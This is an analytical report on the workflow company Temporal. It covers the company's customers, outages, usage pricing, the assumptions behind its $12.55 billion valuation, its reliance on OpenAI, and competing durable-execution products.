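Cursor now starts a Workflow for each round of work and keeps the text that users see in separate storage. Its release system still caused an outage when old Workers shut down before Temporal had switched to the new ones. Cursor eventually fixed this with Temporal's controller for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Like OpenAI, Cursor also replays real histories before it accepts a code change.

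### How much of this work involves agents?

Public evidence doesn't allow a good estimate. Cursor, Emergent and Replit clearly run agents. Snap's Stories and JPMorgan's payments appear to be ordinary processes, as does most of what Netflix has described. OpenAI's image generation uses an AI model, but it isn't an agent because the program takes every request through much the same steps.

The published volumes also cover only a small part of Temporal Cloud, which processed 1.9 trillion billable Actions in August 2026. Netflix, Cursor and Emergent together account for about 10 billion a month, or 0.5% of that. If every Snap Story and every OpenAI image took ten Actions, which is only a guess, they would add about 170 billion and bring the total to about a tenth of August's volume.

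Temporal labels Emergent's Actions "agent Actions," so it can apparently distinguish them from other Actions for at least one customer. It hasn't published a similar figure for the whole service.

#### Mistral's Workflows

The French AI company Mistral sells a product called Workflows that is built on Temporal (Mistral AI's *Workflows for work that runs the business*, 2026, and the product's documentation, *What is Mistral Workflows?*). Mistral runs the Temporal Service for its customers, who run the Workers on their own machines. Mistral also added features for streaming, large data, monitoring and keeping customers separate.

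Mistral therefore seems to use the free software. If so, Temporal earns no cloud revenue from the activity of Mistral's customers. The named users include the chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and France's public employment service.

Mistral's examples of their work are mostly fixed processes with AI in some of the steps. In one, the program checks shipping documents against customs rules, waits for a person to approve anything unusual and then releases the cargo. The product can also run agents, but Mistral has published no figures for either use.

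### Reported outages

Temporal Cloud has had several failures that stopped or delayed customers' work. On April 4, 2025, customers in one European region had a 30-minute outage in which up to 87% of requests failed. Temporal's *Customers in AWS eu-west-1 may experience elevated latencies and error rates* (2025) traces the outage to a faulty settings change that had no effect until an unrelated update restarted part of the service.

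A bug in June 2026 did less damage but was more awkward for a company that sells reliability. A software update made the Service skip some tasks, so the affected Workflows got stuck. Temporal's *Some customers may be experiencing stuck workflows or activities* (2026) put the early count at a "handful of workflows." Engineers removed the update within about two days of the first notice, but refreshing every Workflow in the affected parts of the system took until June 16.

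Pingoru's *Temporal Outage History* (2026), which copies notices from Temporal's status page, also lists a "major" incident on September 10, four days before the funding announcement. Some Workflows in one American and one Asian region couldn't progress. Temporal mostly fixed the problem within about an hour of its first notice and cleared the remaining cases the next morning.

Pingoru counted 66 incidents from April through October, including 21 in July. Four of the July incidents occurred within eight days and involved slow or failed requests in the same Amazon region. But the count includes a broken download link and a mistaken email about expiring credits, and some of the other incidents began at Amazon or Google.

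Another reason Pingoru's statistics are a poor measure of reliability is that they changed sharply between versions of the page. One version showed an open incident during 46% of the hours in June, and a later version showed 1%. Almost all of the 46% came from the stuck-Workflow bug, which Temporal had classed as only a notice. The later version presumably leaves such notices out.

A Service outage normally pauses a Workflow without erasing its progress, but it may pause everything the company runs in that region at once. Customers can pay for a copy in a second region. Replit says this helped it avoid an incident when its main region had problems, and that it has otherwise had no major incidents it could trace to Temporal Cloud.

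### Customers who left

Nango, which connects companies' software to services such as Salesforce and Slack, replaced Temporal in 2024. In *Migrating from Temporal to a Postgres-based task orchestrator*, Guldener (2024) explains that Nango often ran code written by its users and so could never use Temporal's ability to resume failed Workflows. This was probably because Nango couldn't make its users write deterministic code.

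Without that feature, Temporal was just "a pretty expensive and complex queuing and scheduling system." Nango built a queue of about 300 lines on the database it already had, tested it alongside Temporal and then moved all its customers to the new queue in about a week. The queue handles many millions of tasks a month.

Quo, a business phone service, kept the software but runs it without Temporal Cloud. Quo's *Self-hosted Temporal lessons* says the price per Action "becomes prohibitive" at a certain volume. To run the Service themselves, Quo's engineers tuned the database, split the load between two systems and eventually began moving to a different database because the old one couldn't record Events fast enough.

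To gain speed on the old database, Quo also accepted the risk that a badly timed crash could lose the last few hundred milliseconds of data. Temporal can usually recover by repeating an Activity, but a Signal could disappear after its sender had received confirmation. If that Signal were a manager's approval, the manager would believe it had gone through while the agent kept waiting for it.

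## What does a price of $12.55 billion assume?

Investors valued Temporal at about 50 times its annualized revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. To do well at that price, they need revenue to grow at least fivefold and probably much more. Temporal has recently grown fast enough to make this possible, but it hasn't published its profit or how much of its revenue comes from OpenAI.

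### How free software earns money

Temporal Cloud customers pay for Actions, storage and support. Billable Actions include starting a Workflow or a timer, starting or retrying an Activity, and sending a Signal. Replay is free because it happens on the Worker, according to Temporal's billing documentation, so recovering from a crash adds little to the bill.

Temporal's list price is $50 per million for the first 5 million Actions in a month. The price falls in steps to $25 per million for Actions between 100 million and 200 million, and customers who need more negotiate a discount. At these rates, 200 million Actions in a month cost $5,925, an average of just under $30 per million.

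Storing the history of a running Workflow costs $0.042 per gigabyte per hour, or about $31 per gigabyte per month. Storing the history of a finished Workflow costs one-fortieth of that. Support adds 10% to the bill on the basic plan, and the Business plan charges 10% of usage or $500 a month, whichever is greater. A customer who wants a second copy of its Workflows, for example in another region, pays double for Actions and storage.

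The pizza order from earlier sections takes four Actions: one to start the Workflow, two for its Activities and one for the 30-minute timer. If each order has a 10 KB history that Temporal keeps for 30 days, a million orders in a month would cost about $229 on the basic plan.

| Item | Cost of a million pizza orders |
|---|---|
| 4 million Actions | $200.00 |
| Storage while the orders are running | $0.21 |
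| Storage for 30 days afterward | $7.56 |
| Support | $20.78 |
| Total | $228.55 |

The shop would therefore pay about 0.02 cents per order. An agent that makes 14 model calls and 13 tool calls uses 28 Actions, which cost 0.14 cents. But if the agent has a 1 MB history and waits three weeks for a delivery, storage costs about 2 cents, or 15 times as much as the Actions. Customers can avoid most of this storage cost by keeping large data in their own storage.

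The number of Actions also depends on how developers write the program. A 30-second chatbot answer needs one Action for the model call. Using Workflow Streams adds about 150 Signals and 150 Updates, bringing the total to about 300 Actions. Temporal's volume can therefore rise sharply without its customers getting much more done.

### The September figures

Temporal published most of its growth figures with the funding announcement. *Temporal raises $550M, hits $12.55B valuation* (Schlosser, 2026) and other reports give its run rate in dollars.

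| Measure | Latest figure | Increase in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue run rate | Above $250 million | More than 200% |
| Billable Actions in August | 1.9 trillion | More than 350% |
| Paying customers | More than 4,300 | 139% |

An increase of 200% means the run rate tripled, from about $83 million to $250 million. If it rose by the same percentage each month, Temporal's actual revenue over the twelve months was about $152 million, and the price is about 83 times that.

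When customers pay by usage, a run rate can also overstate revenue from temporary work. Suppose a customer spends an extra $1 million in one month to reprocess old data. If Temporal multiplied that month's revenue by twelve, the run rate would be $12 million higher, even if the customer never did it again. Temporal hasn't said which period it used to calculate its run rate.

#### Growth from existing customers

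Net dollar retention is what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then. Temporal says its figure has stayed above 200% since February, up from the 184% it reported in March 2025. So last year's customers, including those who left, now spend more than twice as much in total.

If the actual figures equal the published minimums, customers who paid $83 million a year ago now pay about $167 million, and newer customers pay another $83 million. Investors like this pattern because selling more to an existing customer is usually cheaper than finding a new one.

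But a single large customer can raise the figure a lot. If one customer's spending rose from $1 million to $50 million a year, the others would need to increase theirs by only 43% for retention to reach 200%. OpenAI's 60-fold growth makes something like this possible, but Temporal hasn't published retention without its largest customers.

### Falling revenue per Action

A run rate of $250 million is about $20.8 million a month, or about $11 per million Actions at August's volume of 1.9 trillion. That revenue includes storage and support, so Temporal earns somewhat less than $11 per million from the Actions themselves.

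This is less than half the lowest list price, so Temporal sells most of its Actions at negotiated discounts. The average customer uses about 440 million Actions a month and pays about $4,800 in total, less than the list price of the first 200 million. Most customers probably aren't close to that average, because a few very large ones must account for much of the volume.

Revenue per Action has also fallen by about a third, from about $16 per million Actions to $11, because revenue tripled over the past year while volume rose to 4.5 times its earlier level. This is a rough estimate, since Temporal said "more than" for both increases. If revenue had risen 250% rather than 200%, the drop would be 22%.

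Some decline in revenue per Action is normal when a company gives volume discounts and its largest customers grow fastest. Revenue still grows while volume more than quadruples each year. But if revenue per Action continues to fall by a third annually, volume must grow 50% a year to keep revenue flat and triple each year to double it.

### Figures that are hard to reconcile

Temporal's customer counts don't form a consistent series.

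| Date | Customers |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 1,500 paying |
| March 2025 | Over 2,500 |
| September 2025 | About 1,800 paying, implied by 139% growth |
| May 2026 | Over 1,500 paying in one account, over 3,000 in another |
| September 2026 | More than 4,300 paying |

The two customer figures for May 2026 come from daily.dev summaries of articles about the same conference. *Temporal hits 3,000 paying customers with its crash-proof workflow engine* gives 3,000, and another summary gives 1,500. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Temporal's *Who We Are*, labeled "FY2027", lists more than 2,900 customers. The lower figure matches an announcement Temporal made in August 2024, so somebody probably reused the old number.

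The March 2025 figure is harder to explain, because it appears to show that Temporal lost 700 customers in six months while its revenue was growing quickly. The most likely reason is that Temporal counted customers differently. The March release said that over 2,500 customers had "adopted" Temporal Cloud, which could include accounts that used free credits and had never paid. If all 2,500 were paying, the number of customers has grown about 72% in eighteen months, which is far slower than 139% in one year.

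The customer count is of limited use in judging the price, because a customer who pays $5 a month counts the same as OpenAI. The basic plan has no monthly minimum, so Temporal could add thousands of small accounts with little effect on revenue.

#### Uneven revenue growth

According to The Next Web, Temporal said that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million as of February 2026. Combined with September's figures, this implies that the run rate rose only 20% between September 2025 and February 2026, from $83 million to $100 million, and then 150% in the next seven months.

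A simpler explanation is that revenue had passed $100 million before February. If it grew steadily between the two Septembers, it would have been about $130 million in February. Recurring revenue can also differ from a run rate, because it often counts only revenue that a company expects to continue.

How the September price compares with the previous one depends on Temporal's revenue in February. If revenue was $100 million, the $5 billion valuation was also 50 times revenue, and the whole increase since then reflects revenue growth. If it was $130 million, the February multiple was only 38, and investors in September paid more for each dollar of revenue.

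#### Two counts of Actions

Temporal said in a 2024 post that Temporal Cloud handled over 15 billion Actions a day, or about 450 billion a month. The figure in the August 2024 release was 130 billion a month.

The lower figure fits better with the lifetime total of 9.1 trillion Actions that Temporal reported in February 2026. At the higher figure of 450 billion a month, the service would have passed that total before the end of 2025 even without growth. The higher figure may include operations that Temporal doesn't bill for, or it may be a mistake. The August 2026 figure of 1.9 trillion is explicitly a count of billable Actions, so it is the safer basis for calculations.

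### How long the growth has to last

A company growing this fast can sell for 50 times its revenue, but a mature one rarely does. If investors eventually value Temporal at ten times its revenue, it would need $1.255 billion in annual revenue, about five times its current run rate, to be worth $12.55 billion. Ten times revenue is a generous assumption, since most listed software companies have historically sold for less.

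At an annual growth rate of *g*, this takes ln(5.02) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual revenue growth | Years to reach $1.255 billion | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 1.5 | Early 2028 |
| 100% (doubling) | 2.3 | Early 2029 |
| 50% | 4.0 | Autumn 2030 |
| 25% | 7.2 | Late 2033 |

Growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger. If Temporal's revenue triples for one more year and then doubles annually, it will reach the target in about 1.7 years.

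Reaching the target only gets the investors their money back. To triple it in five years, they need Temporal to be worth $37.65 billion. At ten times revenue, the company would need almost $3.8 billion in annual sales, which requires growth of 72% a year. New shares issued to employees or later investors would raise the requirement.

### What investors pay for similar companies

The best available comparison for growth is Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Like Temporal, it gives away open-source software and sells a cloud service, and the two companies share several investors, including Lightspeed, Sequoia and GIC.

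Grafana Labs (2025) announced that it had passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue and 7,000 customers. Eleven months later, Grafana Labs (2026) reported more than $600 million and 10,000 customers. Its recurring revenue had grown by about 50%, and at that rate Temporal would need four years to reach $1.255 billion. Grafana shows that an open-source company can still grow this fast at more than twice Temporal's current size.

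The two companies also earn almost the same per customer, about $60,000 a year at Grafana and $58,000 at Temporal. Temporal's price therefore depends on much faster growth rather than unusually valuable customers. Grafana would be worth $30 billion at 50 times revenue.

OpenAI, Temporal's largest customer, is a useful comparison for price, though it is a very different business. Sacra's *OpenAI* estimates its valuation at $1.25 trillion and its annualized revenue at $40 billion in July 2026, a multiple of about 31. By this measure, investors paid about 60% more for a dollar of Temporal's revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's. They may expect Temporal to grow faster because it is much smaller. An extra $250 million would double Temporal's revenue but add less than 1% to OpenAI's.

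Other startups have raised money at similar valuations. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) reported in August that Lovable, a Temporal customer that makes a tool for building apps with AI, had doubled its valuation to $13.3 billion. The legal AI company Legora raised $550 million in October at a valuation of $8.8 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Legal AI startup Legora raises $550M at $8.8B*). In August, its rival Harvey was seeking a valuation of $15.5 billion.

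These deals show that Temporal's price was not unusual for an AI startup in 2026. They are much weaker evidence that the price was right, because the same optimism about AI affects all of them. If investors lose that optimism, the prices will probably fall together.

### The investors' case

Lightspeed argues that companies will shift a growing share of their labor spending to AI as agents take over work from people, and that they will need software to keep those agents reliable. a16z's *Investing in Temporal* calls the software that runs agents' steps "a central piece of the emerging AI agent stack." Abbas told GeekWire that AI had put Temporal's old problem "on steroids."

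All three have a financial interest in Temporal, but the company's growth supports their argument up to a point. Existing customers have greatly increased their use of the product, which would be unlikely if it didn't work. The Next Web adds a second condition, that Temporal keep a large share of what companies spend on making agents reliable.

At today's price of $11 per million Actions, revenue of $1.255 billion would require about 114 trillion Actions a year, five times August's rate. If all of these came from agents that use 28 Actions per run, customers would have to run them 11 billion times a day, more than once for every person in the world.

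Longer jobs make the figure more realistic. An agent that makes 1,352 model calls and as many tool calls uses about 2,700 Actions, so 115 million such jobs a day would be enough. Ordinary work such as payments would also supply some of the revenue. The price therefore makes more sense if agents often run for thousands of steps than if most finish in ten or twenty.

If revenue per Action keeps falling, volume has to grow faster than revenue. If each year revenue doubled and revenue per Action fell by a third, Temporal would reach its target in 2.3 years. It would then be processing about 25 trillion Actions a month, 13 times August's volume.

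Temporal could also charge more. At $11 per million Actions, it earns about 3 cents from a 2,700-Action job that might replace hours of human work, and the customer probably pays far more than that for the job's model calls. Smaller customers might hardly notice if the price doubled, but the largest customers, who provide much of the volume, would notice, and they can run the free version instead.

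#### How much of the growth comes from AI?

In February, Temporal said that "AI-native companies" accounted for 1.86 trillion of its 9.1 trillion lifetime Actions, or about 20%. That share is based on the type of customer and doesn't measure use by agents, since an AI company may use Temporal for billing and a bank may use it for agents.

The current share is also higher than the lifetime share, because many of these customers joined recently and grew quickly. Still, about 80% of the Actions up to February came from other companies. That gives Temporal some protection if spending on agents falls short of expectations, but a business built mainly on payments and order handling would be unlikely to sell for 50 times revenue.

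### Dependence on OpenAI

OpenAI is reportedly Temporal's largest customer, though Singh calls it only "one of Temporal's biggest customers." Neither company has published its share of revenue.

Based on the lifetime figures, OpenAI accounted for at most about 20% of all Actions up to February, if Temporal counts it among the AI-native companies. Its share may have risen since. But its share of revenue is probably lower than its share of Actions, because the largest customers get the largest discounts.

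Suppose OpenAI provides 20% of Temporal's revenue, or $50 million a year, up from $1 million a year earlier. If OpenAI left, Temporal's annual revenue would fall from $250 million to $200 million, and the $12.55 billion price would rise from about 50 times revenue to about 63 times.

| | With OpenAI | Without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $250 million | $200 million |
| Growth in a year | 200% | 140% |
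| Net dollar retention | 200% | 140% |
| Company's value at 50 times run rate | $12.5 billion | $10 billion |

If the other customers' spending kept doubling every year, the direct loss would delay Temporal in reaching $1.255 billion in revenue by only about four months. The greater danger is that investors would no longer pay 50 times revenue for a company that was growing more slowly and had lost its best-known customer. At 30 times revenue, Temporal would be worth $6 billion, less than half its September price.

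OpenAI is unlikely to leave Temporal for lack of money. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* cites a report that its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by the end of February. A bill of $50 million would be about 0.1% of the $40 billion that Sacra estimated in July. But a company under pressure to cut costs may scrutinize even small bills, and *OpenAI revenue falls short, models play hopscotch* (Hof, 2026) reported a revenue shortfall in October.

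A more likely risk is that OpenAI replaces Temporal Cloud with something it runs itself. Investors in Datadog, a listed company that sells monitoring software, face a similar risk. The Pragmatic Engineer, which reported that OpenAI was spending around $170 million a year on Datadog, asked "for how much longer?" Temporal may be easier to leave in one respect, since OpenAI could keep its Workflow code and run the free version of the Service. But OpenAI would then have to handle an enormous volume itself, and its Temporal team has only four engineers.

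Other suppliers also benefit from OpenAI's growth. The Information's headline *ClickHouse’s Recurring Revenue Passes $350 Million as OpenAI, Agent Use Jumps* links that database company's sales to OpenAI. An investor who owns shares in several such companies may be less diversified than they appear.

#### How quickly usage could fall

Customers can spend less without leaving Temporal. OpenAI already limits the capacity that many of its teams can use. Developers can also run several short steps as Local Activities within one Workflow Task. Temporal bills these together as a single Action, so a customer that runs ten quick steps this way could pay for one Action instead of ten.

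The disadvantage of charging by usage is that pay-as-you-go customers see the savings on their next monthly bill. Usage pricing let OpenAI's spending grow without a new contract for every project, and it would let that spending shrink just as easily.

Long-term contracts provide some protection. Large customers can get discounts by committing to a minimum annual spend for one, two or three years. Temporal lets them carry over unused credits if they renew at the same level or higher, which discourages them from cutting back. It hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from these commitments or when the largest ones expire.

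### Undisclosed profit

Temporal hasn't said whether it makes a profit. Its run rate is about $440,000 for each of its 570 employees, which could be enough to cover its costs. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office expenses, staff would cost $171 million, leaving $79 million of the run rate for everything else.

The main remaining cost is probably the computers that run Temporal Cloud. At August's volume, $79 million a year is about $3.50 per million Actions. If computing costs more than that, Temporal loses money at its current size. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed staff cost, and Temporal is still hiring, so it isn't enough to determine whether the company is profitable.

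The New Stack's *Temporal's agent of change* reports that Temporal's spending on AI for its own work rose fivefold this year while its revenue doubled, and that Abbas has no proof of a link between the two. We can't tell whether the increase in spending matters to the company's finances without knowing the amount.

Investors at this stage often accept losses in return for growth, and the $550 million could cover a loss of $100 million a year for more than five years. But the price ultimately depends on profit. If Temporal reaches $1.255 billion in revenue with a 25% profit margin, it will earn about $314 million a year, and the September price will be 40 times its annual profit. At a 10% margin, the price will be 100 times its annual profit.

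## Can customers get the same thing elsewhere?

Customers can mostly get the same thing elsewhere. They can run Temporal's software without paying for Temporal Cloud, and at least six competing products also let a program continue after a crash without starting over. These products differ mainly in who keeps the record of a program's progress and how developers have to write their code. Leaving Temporal is harder than choosing a rival at the start, because Workflows that are already running can't move to another product.

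### Hosting Temporal's own code

The nearest substitute for Temporal Cloud is the free version under the MIT License. Co-founder Maxim Fateev called it "fully featured" in Madrona's podcast interview *Temporal Founders Bet on Open Source and Developers to Build Invincible Applications*. Developers can switch a program between the two by changing the connection string, the setting that determines which Service the Workers contact.

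The free version is "fully featured" in what developers can write with it, but it lacks some of what a large company needs to run the Service. Temporal says in its production readiness checklist that this version has no built-in way to give employees different access rights by role and no audit log of who did what, so a bank would have to build both. A company with several Temporal Services would also need its own software to manage them together.

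Capacity is harder to fix later. The Service divides its Workflows among shards, and the number of shards often limits how much work it can handle. The company chooses this number when it sets up the Service and can't change it afterward. If the number is too low, the company has to build a new Service and migrate to it.

Upgrades take regular work too. Temporal releases new versions as often as every two weeks, and companies have to install the minor versions in order. A company that falls ten minor versions behind must do ten upgrades, each of which could interrupt service. Temporal recommends 99.99% availability for critical work, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

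Temporal benefits if this list puts people off. But Quo's database troubles after it left Temporal Cloud suggest that the difficulties are real.

For most customers, hosting the software themselves probably isn't worth it. The average Temporal Cloud customer pays about $58,000 a year, roughly a fifth of the $300,000 assumed earlier for an engineer. Even if the servers were free, hosting would save that customer money only if it took less than a fifth of one engineer's time. A small team that can tolerate outages might stay under that limit by running a single server. A company with a $3 million bill could afford several engineers to run the software.

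In an interview transcribed in longform.social's *Maxim Fateev*, Fateev says that at large scale, Temporal Cloud is often cheaper than self-hosting even before counting staff, because Temporal built a database specifically for this work. Quo found self-hosting cheaper. Which is cheaper probably depends on the discount a customer negotiates and how well its engineers run the free version. Among large companies, Datadog and Salesforce self-host successfully, according to Fateev, while Netflix moved to Temporal Cloud.

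### Does free software protect the business?

Temporal gives its main product away as open-source software, a strategy Software Engineering Daily calls "central to its moat." Fateev explains that customers use Temporal for their most important systems. A large company would not have trusted a 30-person startup with its payments if the startup's failure could have shut them down. Customers can keep using the free version without Temporal, so they are more willing to depend on the company.

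Fateev therefore thinks changing the license would be the worst thing Temporal could do for its business. Customers would suddenly be locked in, and many might leave.

The argument is convincing, but this protection also means Temporal can't charge a customer much more than it would cost that customer to run the software itself.

Fateev also admits that no company can guarantee its future conduct. But Temporal can't take back the code it has already released under the MIT License, so others could continue developing the last free version. Temporal itself began as a fork (an independent continuation) of Uber's Cadence.

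The license also lets a cloud provider sell the same software. Asked about Amazon doing this, Fateev said it would be the best thing that could happen to Temporal, because Amazon would make durable execution much better known. Amazon would need to build its own specialized database to match Temporal Cloud's performance, and without one, Fateev expected it to win mainly small customers.

Amazon has since entered the market with its own design. Temporal's revenue run rate still tripled in the year to September 2026, so the new competition hasn't visibly hurt it. That fits Fateev's prediction, but the growth in AI could have hidden any loss of customers to Amazon.

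### What the cloud providers sell

#### Amazon Web Services

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has two products that compete with Temporal. With the older one, Step Functions, the developer describes a job as a graph of steps, in AWS's own notation or a visual editor. AWS keeps track of where each run is in the graph. After a failure, it continues from there without replaying the customer's code, so the code doesn't have to be deterministic. But a complicated agent loop is easier to write in a programming language than to describe as a graph.

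Lambda durable functions, which AWS (2025) announced on December 2, 2025, are much closer to Temporal. According to AWS's *Lambda durable functions*, the developer writes ordinary code and wraps each outside call in a "step." Lambda saves the result of every step, and after a crash or a long wait it replays the function as Temporal does. AWS's *Basic concepts* adds that the code must be deterministic for replay to work.

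A durable function can run for up to a year, and AWS doesn't charge for computing while it waits. That is long enough for an agent that waits three weeks for a delivery, but not for a subscription that lasts several years. Depot, which uses durable functions, quickly ran into their 256 KB limit on the result of a step, whereas Temporal allows 2 MB. A model's answer will rarely reach 256 KB, but a long document returned by a tool could.

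AWS is also Temporal's partner. Customers can buy Temporal through AWS's online marketplace, and Temporal works with Strands, AWS's library for building agents. SiliconANGLE's *Temporal's durable execution platform partners with AWS* (2026), part of a series that AWS sponsors, describes these arrangements. Temporal's Serverless Workers can also run on Lambda, so a Lambda customer can choose either company to keep the record.

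AWS earns money from the customer's computing whether the customer uses Temporal or AWS's own durable functions, so it has a reason to cooperate with Temporal. But it presumably keeps more of what the customer spends if they choose durable functions, and it can promote those to every developer who already uses Lambda.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft's Durable Task is related to Temporal because it grew out of the framework that Abbas co-created at Microsoft. The customer's program runs in a worker process, and a managed service called the Durable Task Scheduler stores its progress and assigns the work. Temporal divides the job between its Workers and Temporal Cloud in much the same way.

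On November 9, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of an extension that connects Durable Task to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft says developers can make an existing agent durable by registering it with the extension, without changing the agent's logic. The extension supports Python and .NET, Microsoft's programming platform.

In an example from *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026), a support agent opens a ticket, but the app times out before it gets the reply. The conversation shows what the user asked for, but not whether the agent finished. The extension therefore keeps a separate record of completed turns, each covering one request and the agent's full response. If the app sends the same request again, the extension recognizes it and doesn't repeat the turn, even if it has deleted the older messages to save space.

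This protection starts only when the extension has saved the completed turn. If a crash comes after the tool opens the ticket but before the turn is saved, the agent may open a second ticket unless the tool is idempotent. Temporal has the same weakness for a shorter time, because it saves each tool result separately. If a crash comes just before the end of a turn with 13 tool calls, the agent could repeat all 13 with Microsoft's extension, but only the last one with Temporal.

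Developers can get a more detailed record from Microsoft by using a different agent library, Pydantic AI. *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* (Dresher, 2026) describes an integration that saves every model answer and tool result. Dresher still advises developers to make tools idempotent.

#### Cloudflare

Cloudflare Workflows uses a similar method on Cloudflare's network. The developer names each step, and Cloudflare saves the step's result under that name. When the program restarts, it skips the steps that already have a saved result. The names therefore have to stay the same between attempts, and any code that changes something outside the program belongs inside a step.

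### Libraries and journaling servers

DBOS's library runs inside the customer's program and saves the result of each finished step in the customer's own Postgres database, so it doesn't need a separate record-keeping server. After a crash, the library finds the unfinished runs in the database and calls their functions again, using the saved results instead of repeating the finished steps.

This suits a company that already runs Postgres and doesn't want to maintain another system. When a step only changes data in that database, the library can save the change and the record of the step in a single transaction, so a crash can't leave one saved without the other. Calls to outside services, such as one to charge a card, don't get this protection.

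Restate is closer to Temporal. It has a separate server, but that server is a single program that needs no outside database. According to *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026), the server writes every model answer and tool result to a log before the customer's program continues. If the customer's program crashes, Restate detects the crash, runs the code again and returns the saved results. Customers can run the server themselves or use Restate's hosted version, much as they can with Temporal.

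Many agent frameworks also save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state at certain points. After a crash, the framework loads the latest copy and continues from there.

| Product | What it records | Where the customer's code runs | What the developer must do | Who operates the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Each Activity, timer and message | Customer's machines or cloud account | Write deterministic Workflow code | Temporal or the customer |
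| AWS Step Functions | Position in a graph of steps | Lambda or other services | Describe the job as a graph | AWS |
| Lambda durable functions | Each step and wait | Lambda | Keep code outside steps deterministic | AWS |
| Microsoft Durable Task | Each activity, or each turn in Agent Framework | Customer's machines or Azure | Keep the coordinating code deterministic | Microsoft |
| Cloudflare Workflows | Each named step | Cloudflare's network | Keep step names stable | Cloudflare |
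| DBOS | Each step | Inside the customer's program | Keep the coordinating code deterministic | The customer |
| Restate | Each step | Customer's machines or serverless functions | Keep code outside steps deterministic | Restate or the customer |
| Framework checkpoints | State at certain boundaries | Inside the customer's program | Follow the framework's structure | The customer |

The basic method is not unique to Temporal. Temporal's remaining advantages are its record with large customers, its independence from any one cloud provider and the range of programming languages it supports. Fateev says competitors underestimate the language support, because each language needs its own way of making code run in the same order every time.

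Scale is harder to compare. Preeti Somal, Temporal's head of engineering, told SiliconANGLE that the platform had scaled to 150,000 Actions per second. That figure is presumably for one customer, since the whole service averaged about 700,000 per second in August. Few companies need anything close to either rate. AWS's product would probably work just as well for a company that runs a few thousand short jobs a day on Lambda.

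### Are checkpoints good enough?

Checkpoints are the easiest alternative to Temporal for many developers, because the agent framework they already use may include them. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each node in a graph, Google's Agent Development Kit saves events, and Mastra saves the state after each step. Van Dongen argues that these features leave "80% of the hard work" to the developer. Restate sells an alternative to them, and Van Dongen's post gives no measurements to support the figure.

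In Van Dongen's main example, a tool is meant to call an outside service, send an email and write to a database, but the process crashes after sending the email. If the framework saves a checkpoint only when the whole tool has finished, a restart calls the service again and sends a second email.

But in this example, the size of the steps matters more than whether the product uses checkpoints or durable execution. A developer would get the same second email in Temporal by putting all three calls in one Activity, and would usually avoid it in LangGraph by putting each call in its own node.

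Smaller steps don't remove the problem completely either. Van Dongen says that with durable execution the tool resumes at the third call, but it does so only if the system saved the second call's result before the crash. Otherwise LangGraph, Temporal and Restate would all send the email again.

The argument is stronger on crash recovery. A library stops when its process stops, so something else has to detect the crash, find the right run and restart it. Temporal's Service does this automatically. A company that uses checkpoints can build the same thing with a queue and some code, but then has to maintain another system. DBOS has the same limitation if nothing restarts the customer's program.

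Some frameworks also handle waiting poorly. Van Dongen says that they can pause for a person's approval but can't combine this with a timer that survives a restart. An agent needs both if it has to remind a manager every 24 hours and then ask someone else. It also needs protection against a user who clicks twice and starts two agents in the same conversation, which checkpoints alone don't provide.

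The problem Van Dongen describes with code changes affects Temporal users too. Suppose a tool rates the fraud risk of a payment from 0 to 10, and a new version rates it from 0 to 100. An agent that got a score of 10 from the old tool may continue with the new instructions and treat a very suspicious payment as safe. On Temporal, a replay test could easily miss this, because the program still issues the same Commands. The developer would have to pin each run to the version it started on.

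Evidence from use is limited. In InfoQ's *Runtime-Agnostic AI Workflows*, an engineer describes agents at the financial company Brex that run about 100 times a day for 20 to 60 minutes each. Almost 4% of runs used to fail, because any interruption erased all their progress. After Brex moved the agents to Temporal, 99.9% of runs finished, so failures fell from about four a day to about one every ten days.

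This is good evidence for saving progress, but it doesn't show how well checkpoints would have worked, because the old system apparently saved nothing. Checkpoints are probably enough for an agent that takes five steps while the user watches, since the user can just try again. The case for a full durable execution system is much stronger when an agent runs unattended for days and spends money.

### How hard is it to switch?

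How hard it is to leave Temporal depends first on the customer's code. Activities are mostly ordinary functions, so much of their code can move unchanged. Developers would have to replace the Temporal commands that Workflow code uses for timers, Signals and Activities.

Code is tied to Temporal more closely in some languages than in others. In Go and Java, developers must use Temporal's functions to run several tasks at once. In TypeScript, Temporal runs Workflow code in a sandbox that makes even the clock and random numbers repeatable, according to Fateev. More of the code can therefore look like ordinary TypeScript.

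The difficulty of switching also depends on where the customer moves. Code that is already deterministic, with idempotent steps, suits Lambda durable functions, DBOS or Restate fairly well. Moving to Step Functions would mean redesigning each Workflow as a graph. Nango's one-week move to its own queue is a poor guide for other customers, because Nango had never relied on Temporal to resume Workflows.

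#### Keeping the logic separate

Brex made its code less dependent on Temporal. Its developers write the order of an agent's steps as a plain function with no references to Temporal. In InfoQ's example, the function looks up a business's website and then uses a model to classify the business. A separate piece of code, called an adapter, turns each step into a Temporal Activity.

Brex did this mainly to test its agents. Developers want to run an agent on hundreds of examples after every small change to a prompt, and Temporal's record-keeping makes that slow. A second adapter runs the same function without Temporal and supplies saved website data, but the model calls are still real. Both adapters use the same function, so the version Brex tests always matches the version its customers use.

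In principle, Brex could also replace Temporal with Restate by writing a third adapter. InfoQ calls such changes "adapter swaps, not rewrites." The article reports that Brex has changed its testing platform more than once, but it doesn't describe replacing Temporal, which would be a harder test of that claim.

With this method, developers can't use Signals, timers or other Temporal features directly, so Brex's five-person platform team has to add each one to the shared interface and to every adapter. Developers also lose the visual tools that come with some frameworks. The agents that benefit most from Temporal, such as those that spend weeks waiting for approvals and deliveries, are the hardest to separate from it because they depend heavily on Signals and timers.

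#### Runs that are still in progress

Separating the code doesn't help with Workflows that have already started. Temporal records their progress in its Event History, which a rival product can't replay. The usual solution is to start all new runs on the new system and keep Temporal until the existing runs finish.

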